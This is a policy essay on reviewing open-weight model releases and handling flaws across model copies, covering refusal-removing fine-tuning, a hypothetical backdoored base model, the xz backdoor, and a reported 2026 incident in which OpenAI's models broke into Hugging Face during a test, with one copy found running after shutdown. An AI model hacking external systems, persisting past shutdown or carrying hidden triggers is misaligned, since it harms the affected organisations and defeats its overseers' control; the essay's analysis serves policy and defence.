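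When maintainers find a security flaw in a program, they publish a corrected version, and most users install it because the flaw threatens them. A model that could help someone break into computer networks mainly threatens other people, and a person who wants to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer version. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once it released the weights of these two models, attackers could retrain them to cause harm, and the company could not add safeguards or withdraw access.

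Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, bringing its refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0% while keeping its scores on general tests. A review that examines only the published version can therefore show what a careless user might do with a model, but gives much less evidence of what a determined attacker might do.

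Several groups could act before a model reaches its users. The table is based on Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, guidance from a 2024 workshop held with GitHub.

| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Developers of base models | Filter the training data, test for misuse with outside experts, and offer restricted access before publishing the weights |
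| People who adapt models | Test the adapted version and keep or strengthen its safeguards |
| Hosting services | Check a model's documentation and safety guidance before accepting it |
| Application developers | Add filters and limits that suit their product |

Only the developer of the base model can act before copies are public. If the developer skips the tests, a hosting service can refuse to list the model, but by then the developer may have published it elsewhere.

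### What Apache and Debian check

The Apache Software Foundation's *Release Policy* requires a release to have at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee and more votes for than against. Nobody can veto a release. Before voting in favour, a member must download the source code, check its cryptographic signatures and licences, compile it and test it on their own machine. Votes normally stay open for at least 72 hours, but a committee can shorten that for an urgent security fix.

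The vote makes the release an official act of the foundation, which helps protect volunteers if somebody sues. It usually isn't an outside check, because the voters run the project themselves. The Apache Software Foundation makes an exception for new projects. Until they graduate from its Incubator, a separate committee that oversees all of them holds the binding vote on their releases.

Debian's check is closer to an outside review. A team of delegates examines packages new to Debian before they enter the archive from which users install software. The team mostly looks for missing source code, wrongly documented licences and breaches of packaging policy. Debian tells its developers that "we don't test packages" and expects the maintainer to find serious bugs.

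For years, developers struggled to predict what Debian's reviewers would accept. Faraone (2025), in *NEW review & revision process (or lack thereof)*, complained that the team almost never published advisory opinions. Developers could learn whether a package met the rules only by checking whether it was in the archive. Debian gave the review work to a separate team at the start of 2026. According to Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the new team promises to cite a specific rule for every rejection, leave public notes on delayed packages and avoid inventing requirements as it goes. A developer who disagrees can reply to the team, raise the matter on a public mailing list and, if the team has exceeded its authority, go to the project leader.

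Neither organisation checks whether people could use the software to hurt others. Debian distributes John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, because its licence and source code meet Debian's requirements. A community that wanted to review models could borrow the voting rules and appeals process, but it would need different tests and much more equipment. An Apache volunteer can compile most programs on a laptop, while someone reviewing Amazon's Ergo would have to download 2.2 terabytes and rent a server to run it.

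### Enforcement needs a control point

Debian's reviewers can enforce their decisions because developers want their packages in Debian's archive. Any binding review of models would need something similar, which leads to an awkward argument:

1. A review rule binds developers only if someone can withhold something they need.
2. Whoever can withhold it holds a control point.
3. A company can capture a control point and use it against its rivals.

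If all three are true, a binding review makes dangerous releases harder but also creates a new way to capture the ecosystem. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 already comes close to this, because Z.ai runs the security review that very large hosting businesses, including some competitors, must pass. Z.ai may run it fairly, but a company it rejected could not go to another reviewer.

The first premise seems right for rules that have to hold against a developer's wishes. Developers sometimes delay a release voluntarily, as DeepSeek promises to do in its new risk policy. But DeepSeek can change that policy, just as a hub can change its promise to stay neutral, so the policy gives the public only limited protection.

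The second premise is weaker, because many separate parties may control what developers need. If thousands of hospitals each refused to use unreviewed models, developers would have a strong reason to seek a review, but no single hospital could block a release. This pressure works only on developers who need respectable customers for their models.

**Separating the reviewer from the owner** addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face and also reviewed models for it, Nvidia could delay a model tuned for AMD's chips. An independent reviewer would have less reason to do that. But if the hub paid all the reviewer's costs and could cancel the contract at will, the reviewer would have little real independence.

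**Several accredited reviewers** would make it harder for a company to control the process by capturing one of them, but the protection depends on how many approvals a model needs. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each independently approves a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the developer can ask all three and needs only one approval, the chance that a dangerous model gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it needs two approvals, the chance falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Requiring all three would cut it to 0.1%, but if each reviewer also wrongly rejected 10% of safe models, about 27% of safe models would fail.

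Requiring approval from two out of three reviewers looks like the best of these rules, because one captured reviewer could neither approve nor block a model alone. But the figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, and reviewers who all used the same public tests would tend to miss the same dangers.

Published criteria help outsiders notice when a reviewer treats competing developers differently. They also let developers train their models to pass, so a reviewer might publish the required score but keep the test questions secret. Some questions about biology or hacking would be too dangerous to publish anyway.

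Appeals are useful only if they are quick. Interest in a new open model fades so fast that a reviewer could seriously harm a rival by taking two months to approve its model. Approving models automatically after a fixed time would remove that power, but a dangerous model could then be released because the reviewer was short of staff. Passing overdue cases to another reviewer seems safer.

**Labeling models instead of banning them** does the most to reduce the power of whoever controls review. A hub could mark each model as reviewed or unreviewed and let people download either. A hospital could then avoid unreviewed models, and a small developer could still publish without permission. Labels help with risks from careless use, but a criminal looking for a model without safeguards would ignore them, so preventing deliberate misuse requires someone to stop or delay the release.

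### Who could require a review?

The table lists the likeliest candidates and what each could withhold.

| Who | What they could withhold | How a developer could avoid the review |
|---|---|---|
| A hub | A listing at an address people already use | Publish on another hub or its own site |
| A foundation | Admission and the use of its name | Stay outside, as the developers of the leading models do |
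| The owner of a certification mark | The mark | Release the model without it |
| The owner of a base model | Permission to publish derivatives | Choose another base model |
| A funder of computing | Processors or money | Find private funding |
| A government | Access to its market, or its own purchases | Publish from another country |

A **hub** could keep more people from finding a model than any other reviewer could. The Partnership on AI suggests that, before a model is uploaded, hosting services could review documents covering its data, known limits, safety tests and guidance for users. As in Debian's check, the hub would read the developer's documents without testing the model. The Partnership warns that this review would slow down projects that release frequent versions and could make the hub a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

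A hub also couldn't review every model. Spending one hour on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take 1,500 people a full year. The hub would have to concentrate on new base models above some size or level of ability, and many dangerous derivatives would go unreviewed because they cost so little to make.

A low cost of leaving a hub protects developers from a bad owner, but it also lets them escape a good safety rule. Suppose a review costs a developer $50,000. If moving to another hub costs $200,000, the developer will probably accept the review, but if a good export tool has cut the cost of moving to $10,000, the developer may leave. Several hubs could solve this by adopting the same rule, though together they would then hold a stronger control point than any of them does now.

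Apache's Incubator, which requires outsiders to approve a new project's releases, is a useful precedent for foundations. A foundation could require a similar vote, backed by safety tests, before a model can use its name. This would affect few important models today. If its charter allowed it to manage technical work, the PyTorch Foundation could also require vLLM to reject unreviewed models, but anyone could fork vLLM and remove the restriction.

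**Certification marks** are trademarks that show a product meets a standard. US law already includes two of the protections discussed above. A court or the trademark office can cancel a certification mark if its owner sells the kind of product it certifies or refuses to certify products that meet the standard. If Nvidia owned a mark for reviewed models and put it on Nemotron, it could lose the mark. Like other labels, a mark only works if customers care about it.

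Responsible-use licences restrict what people may do with a model after release. BigScience wrote one for BLOOM that bans uses such as giving medical advice and generating false information to harm others. Anyone who shares a derivative must pass on the same restrictions. The licence doesn't require a release review, but a similar licence could require makers of derivatives to have them reviewed before publishing.

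Such a licence is hard to enforce. The Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce it, and that it conflicts with the open-source principle of allowing any use. BigScience never became a legal organisation, so somebody else with rights in BLOOM would have to sue. It is also uncertain whether copyright covers weights. Careful companies, which worry reviewers least, would probably obey the licence, but an anonymous fraudster wouldn't.

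**Computing funders** are in an unusually strong position because they can set conditions before a model exists. The centres that ran the training of BLOOM and Apertus could have required an outside safety test before publication. A funder could also name the reviewers in the grant agreement, so the developer couldn't choose a lenient one later. But Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral don't depend on public supercomputers for their flagship models, so such a rule would mostly bind universities and non-profits.

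### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of the most powerful models to test them but not to wait for approval. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Swiss model Apertus, trained with 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, is below that threshold. Qwen3.8-Max is probably above it, since the assumptions behind its estimated $37 million training cost imply about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

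Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if their model poses a systemic risk. Since August 2025, the developer of a new model in that class has had to:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will
- evaluate the model, including with hostile tests
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
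- protect the model against theft and tampering

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could start fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but that can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

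The law places few duties on people who fine-tune a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A $34 fine-tune uses hundreds of thousands of times less computation than the systemic-risk threshold. The original developer therefore has to test for what others could cheaply do to the model afterwards.

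The United States has a voluntary review of new frontier models, but it reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies. Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. Companies outside the process would therefore struggle to tell whether it treated them fairly. The government could also use its purchasing power. According to the standards institute NIST, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the government, has an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

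A government is harder to buy than a hub, and people can challenge its decisions in court, but it has its own interests. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement carried by NIST that it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's measurements may still have been accurate, but a Chinese developer would have reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would judge its next model neutrally.

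### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b is the most detailed public example of testing before an open-weight release. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on processors, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

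They first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

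The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On the hardest hacking competitions it came within three percentage points of o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks. The retrained gpt-oss was usually a little better at biology than the best open-weight models of the time, but Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models, so the true gap was probably smaller. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

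Comparing a model with those already available makes sense because a release adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Two of the models in the comparison, from Alibaba and Moonshot, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they made gpt-oss look less exceptional. But small increases can add up if everyone uses this method. If ten releases in a row each score three points higher than the last, every reviewer can call the increase small, even though open models will have gained 30 points. Reviewers also need a limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

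OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods. It sent them an early draft and details of the training data, and held a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory skills that the model couldn't have seen in training.

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, while the table in METR (2025) lists eight, probably because METR considered one only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to explain which results would put a model at the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them.

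This was a real but narrow outside check on the method. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI didn't ask METR whether it should release the weights. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but it had to remove a reference to an earlier draft. By the tests for capture, the review let outsiders see more but gave METR no power to overrule OpenAI.

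### Tests of the 2026 models

Governments and companies have tested several Chinese open-weight models since then, at different points in the release.

| Model | Who tested it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Report dated 22 days after Z.ai published the weights |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Report published a week after launch, four days before the planned date for the weights |
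| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai and selected security partners | During a two-week delay between launch and the weights |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on the model's safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking.

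CAISI could download Z.ai's weights from Hugging Face and run them on its own servers, so it didn't need the company's cooperation. Open weights make this kind of independent testing easy after release, but before release an outsider depends on the developer for access.

Kimi K3 shows how a staged release can help. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

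The two institutes called these results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had no announced power to delay the release of the weights, and four days would have left Moonshot little time to respond to a serious finding. A longer gap between launching the model and publishing its weights would give reviewers more time without making paying customers wait.

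Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for security work and judged it so capable that in August it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests, which it hadn't done for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. But attackers who have the weights can undo stronger refusals, so the delay probably did more good if the security partners used it to find and fix flaws in widely used software.

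Two weeks is also short compared with how far open models lag behind closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the UK institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Testers can therefore study a dangerous ability in closed models months before it reaches open ones. They could use that time to agree on tests and limits, so that a review of the next open model could start the day its developer finished training.

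### Does review favour rich companies?

A company with a large safety team can afford reviews that would stop a small developer from releasing a model. If a thorough test with hostile fine-tuning cost $1 million, it would add about 3% to the estimated $37 million processor bill for pre-training a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, but 36% to the $2.75 million bill for Olmo 3. For someone who spent $34 on a fine-tune, the test would cost more than 29,000 times as much as the training.

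Large companies may also promote rules that hurt their open competitors. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models that can hack almost as well as the best models available. He could be right about the danger, but OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models. Smith and colleagues argue that those who define "responsible" openness also decide whose values and interests count. If the companies with the biggest safety teams wrote the criteria, they might well make their own expensive methods the minimum requirement.

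The objection is a good reason to limit who needs a review. A threshold based on training computation or measured ability would exempt nearly all small developers, and makers of ordinary derivatives could rely on the base model's review. A public institute could also test models for free, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The remaining cost would fall mostly on companies that can pay it. Exempting every derivative would leave a gap, so the base model's review would have to include hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did.

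Besides costing money, review before release is hard to combine with open development. Marin develops its models in public on GitHub, so a reviewer would have no private period at the end in which to test the finished weights. Keeping each large model secret until it passed would make the project much less useful to other researchers. A reviewer could instead test checkpoints during training and ask Marin to hold back later ones only if an earlier one came close to a published limit.

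## Handling incidents across many copies of a model

Even a careful release review will miss some flaws, and people will find them after thousands of others have copied the weights. Open-source software projects handle such flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. This works even among competing companies, but it relies on sending everyone a corrected version.

### How software projects handle a flaw

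A person who finds a security flaw in a program reports it privately to the maintainers, who confirm it and write a fix. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date. This embargo gives distributors time to prepare corrected packages. The flaw also gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that a bank and its suppliers can tell they are discussing the same problem. On the agreed date, the maintainers publish the fix and explain the flaw, and users install the update.

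The organisations that distribute Linux compete with each other, but they share early warnings of security flaws through a private mailing list called distros. Openwall, a small security project, runs the list, whose members include Amazon, Debian, Oracle, Red Hat and SUSE. An Oracle engineer explained in an August 2026 discussion with Francis Perron of the Linux Foundation that projects contact the list once they have a fix, so that members can test their packages before the flaw becomes public. The list limits embargoes to 14 days, and its members share tasks such as checking that each flaw is made public on time.

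No member of the list can order the others to keep a flaw secret. They cooperate because a company that leaked one could lose access to future warnings, which are worth far more than a head start on a single flaw. The arrangement favours members, since a small distributor outside the list learns of each flaw no earlier than attackers do.

Hundreds of companies and non-profits can assign CVE numbers, mostly for their own products. Under CVE Program guidance, researchers who use advanced AI to find flaws should not assign a number if the software's supplier assigns its own. The system depends heavily on US government money. Its contract nearly lapsed in April 2025 before the government extended it by 11 months.

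### The xz backdoor

xz is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years, mostly alone. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish releases. In February and March 2024 he, she or they published two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many servers.

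Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to a backdoor in xz. Normally he would have told the maintainers first, but one of them seemed to be responsible, so he wrote to Debian's security team and then to the distros list. Red Hat assigned a CVE number, and Freund published his findings on 29 March. Distributors quickly went back to older versions. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

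Once Freund raised the alarm, rival distributors coped well without anyone in charge of them all. They had a trusted private channel, a shared name for the problem and a safe earlier version. But the backdoor had already been public for 34 days, and none of these arrangements had led anyone to find it. Part of it was only in the release files, so even someone who read every change in the public repository would have missed it.

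The attacker had gained control of a release account by doing work that no company had paid anyone to do. GitHub then disabled the project's repository, which stopped people from downloading the bad versions but also made the project's history harder to investigate.

### Akrites and the flood of reports

By 2026 maintainers were also struggling with the number of security reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws.

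To reduce this burden, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source software, on 25 June. It has 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. They include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Hugging Face or Meta. Members contribute engineers, expertise or money. Perron, who directs the team, said it would normally remove duplicates, confirm each flaw and prepare a patch before contacting a project. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

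That would not have stopped the xz backdoor. xz had an active maintainer, so Akrites would probably have worked with Jia Tan. Its help would have been more useful two years earlier, when Collin was overworked, but he was still active then.

Akrites also gives its staff, and perhaps some of its members, early knowledge of unfixed flaws in software that other companies run. The Linux Foundation emphasises confidentiality, but its announcement doesn't specify which members see a flaw before the fix. In August Perron described the team as still taking shape, so it's too early to judge its results. According to SecurityWeek, the foundation plans to measure success by how many patches people install rather than how many it publishes. This is a sensible measure for software, but nobody could apply it to model weights on machines that never send back any data.

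### A flaw in a base model

Heron is a hypothetical model with 30 billion weights, an Apache 2.0 licence and 5,000 derivatives. A researcher finds that when a prompt contains a certain phrase, Heron writes login code that skips the password check. Someone probably planted the behaviour in its training data.

Many of the derivatives would probably share the flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave a particular year, and further safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. A developer who fine-tuned Heron on medical records would have even less reason to expect that the training had removed the flaw.

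| Step | Who could act | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Heron's developer, or an independent coordinator if the developer is a suspect | The developer has closed or has no address for such reports |
| Confirmation | Anyone with the weights can reproduce the behaviour | Only someone with the training data can look for the cause |
| Embargo | The developer, hubs, large hosting companies and makers of popular derivatives | Too many people need to know |
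| Shared identifier | A body that assigns CVE numbers | The derivatives have other names and version numbers |
| Fix | The developer for Heron, and each maker for their own derivative | Makers have lost interest or no longer have their data |
| Public notice | Hubs and the developer | Nobody knows about some of the copies |

An embargo is hard to keep with this many makers. Suppose each person who hears about the flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 1,000 people, a leak is almost certain. The developer should therefore tell only a few dozen hosts and makers in advance. That could still protect many users, because a small fraction of models accounts for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face.

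**No fix for a model works exactly like a software patch.** The developer could fine-tune Heron to remove the habit and publish new weights, but the new version might behave differently in other ways, so a careful hospital would have to repeat its tests. Makers of derivatives would have to redo their work on the new version, which is easy for anyone who still has the data and cares about the model. The developer could also publish the difference between the old and new weights for makers to add to their own models. This might save them the retraining, but they would have to check that it worked.

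Going back to an earlier version, as Linux distributors did with xz, would work only if Heron had a safe predecessor. Otherwise the quickest protection is a filter in the inference software that blocks the phrase. The filter would work for every derivative without retraining, but publishing the phrase would let attackers exploit copies without the filter.

Many makers wouldn't learn of the problem because records linking their models to Heron would be missing. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 derivatives were built directly on Heron, 1,500 were built on those, and 500 were built on the second group. If each maker has an 80% chance of naming the parent model, a hub could trace 2,400 of the first group, 960 of the second (80% × 80% = 64%), and 256 of the third (about 51%), for a total of 3,616. If only 40% of those makers still maintain their models, about 1,450 derivatives would get a fix, or 29%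 of the 5,000.

Those percentages are made up, but the problem is real. Rai reports that Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, so a report of a flaw "in Qwen" could refer to any of them. Alibaba also counted roughly twice as many derivatives as Hugging Face did in August, and a notice on Hugging Face might never reach the makers of the derivatives it didn't count. The Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open weights, concedes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that modified versions can be hard to trace.

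A hub could recover some missing links by comparing weights, because a lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. The comparison wouldn't catch a model with a different architecture trained on Heron's answers. Whether such a model had picked up the flaw would depend on those answers.

**Offline copies** are the hardest to reach. Linux systems can check for updates automatically, but a program that loads weights from a local disk usually doesn't need to connect to a server. vLLM's maintainers could make it compare each model's checksum with a public list of flawed files at startup. But converting Heron to another format changes the checksum, and a hospital that keeps its servers off the internet would need to get the list some other way.

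Some models, such as BLOOM, no longer have an organisation to fix them. An outside group could act as maintainer of last resort, as Akrites plans to do for software, but it would need computing power as well as programmers. This would work best for a fully open model such as Olmo, because the group could find the planted text in the training data, remove it and repeat the affected part of the training.

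### Safetensors and the power of a default

Most model makers already follow the safety norm of storing weights in Safetensors, a format that contains no executable code, although no rule forced them to. Each file has an index of at most 100 megabytes followed by the raw numbers. The format became common because Hugging Face built it into tools people already used. Transformers, for example, saves models as Safetensors files by default.

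The format was also convenient because programs can load it quickly and read individual weights without opening the whole file, so even developers who didn't worry about hidden code had a reason to use it. In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside security audit, which found no way to run code through the format. The format is now the default on Hugging Face's hub and others. Unlike a mandatory review, the default still lets developers upload the older, riskier formats.

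On 8 April 2026, Safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds its trademark and repository, while two Hugging Face employees still lead its daily work, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, Nvidia will control the hub despite this move and could in principle choose a different default format there.

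Safetensors protects users against malicious files but not malicious models. Heron would write the same insecure login code whatever file format its weights were stored in. The format also does not make it safe to run program files that a developer supplies alongside the weights.

The same approach could help with missing records of descent. The index in a Safetensors file has room for free-form notes, and fine-tuning software already has to identify the model it loads. If the software wrote the parent's name and checksum into every new file, most makers would keep a record without any extra work. A maker who wanted to hide a model's origin could delete the note, but most records are probably missing because people never filled in a form.

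### Reporting flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI needs its own version of coordinated disclosure. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Unlike a software security programme, the scheme would also accept reports of safety problems such as dangerous advice.

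*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they did not work well together. Eight shared reports across organisations in some form, but only three let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the one from MITRE, an American research non-profit, had 53. Informing a dozen companies about a flaw that affected them all could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

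Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. It has only six required questions and shows optional ones when relevant. The team developed it with advice from 49 experts and released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. At that stage it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

One of them is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software disclosures for decades. Its staff can assign CVE numbers and contact other companies whose products share the flaw, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That would be valuable if Heron's developer were a suspect, as Jia Tan was. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA planned to require reports through its own new platform after 17 November 2026, according to a notice on the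 CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. A researcher who wanted both organisations to act might then have to report the same flaw twice.

FLARE-AI makes the first step much easier, but it suits closed models better than open ones. The four developer-run forms in the survey all belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can correct a hosted model for all their customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model like Heron could receive a perfect report and still not know who was running the weights.

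### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The companies' accounts of their response are an unusually full record of how a large AI incident gets handled.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected it with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort alerts, and told the public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had informed law enforcement and hired outside investigators. It said it had found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets, but advised users to replace their access tokens.

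OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate the test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that an OpenAI server name had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

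OpenAI (2026) said in that announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the dates in OpenAI's technical report show that the attack had ended six days earlier and that Hugging Face had already disclosed it. The attacker's own monitoring should have detected it first.

OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike and arranged for two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour. It also told the software supplier JFrog about flaws in a JFrog product, and began notifying the owners of accounts that the models had used on other services.

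Hugging Face fixed the weakness in how it processed datasets, rebuilt the affected machines and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI blocked the test, cut back its research systems' access to the internet and locked away the experimental models. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July.

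OpenAI owned all of those copies and still took six extra days to find the last one. If the dangerous model had been open-weight, with 5,000 derivatives, the company could have stopped only the copies on its own machines.

During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's actions, but their safety filters blocked much of the work, so it switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. The Linux Foundation concluded that the defenders succeeded only because they had access to open models. The incident shows that responders need a capable model they can rely on, but that model needn't be open. A closed provider could approve trusted security teams in advance, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face that kind of access.

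### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, partly in response to the break-in. The alliance promotes open models and tools for security work. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, including Amazon, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. It is now a Linux Foundation project.

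| | Akrites | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fix and disclose flaws in open-source software | Share open tools and lessons for securing AI |
| AI companies taking part | Founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and Reflection AI, among others |
| Notable absentees | Hugging Face and Meta weren't among the founders | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
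| What members contribute | Engineers, expertise or money | Tools, models or research, as they choose |
| Main output so far | A response team and a single disclosure process | Software that members have published, and a draft scheme for sharing incidents |

Z.ai isn't in the Open Secure AI Alliance, although its model did the forensic work that inspired the alliance, as The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* pointed out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the membership list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, and none of the four companies helped found Akrites. If someone found a serious flaw in Alibaba's Qwen, the company best placed to retrain it would be outside both groups.

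Alliance members have published some useful tools. For example, Microsoft's RAMPART turns past incidents into tests that developers can repeat whenever their software changes. But the companies might well have released many of their contributions without the alliance. NVIDIA's list of contributions includes the transfer of Safetensors, which happened more than three months before the alliance launched.

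The alliance's most promising idea is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the draft, members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would warn those affected and publish general lessons. The exchange is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which collects confidential reports to learn from mistakes instead of punishing them, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would also have to keep detailed records of certain incidents, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported.

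According to Cybersecurity Dive, the proposal would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to inform the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. Such an exchange might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their investigations before 20 July, but only if both had belonged to it, and OpenAI isn't a member of the alliance.

SAFE is still a request for comments on the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page. Its draft recommends neutral governance so that no single company controls the findings. This matters because Nvidia and Hugging Face both helped write the draft and may soon have the same owner. In practice, an open-weight developer also often has no list of customers to notify, so the exchange would need to work with the hubs, whose records at least show which accounts have uploaded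 derivatives.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes parts of coordinated disclosure compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *Policy Pulse* (2026) advised manufacturers to set up a channel for receiving reports before these requirements took effect.

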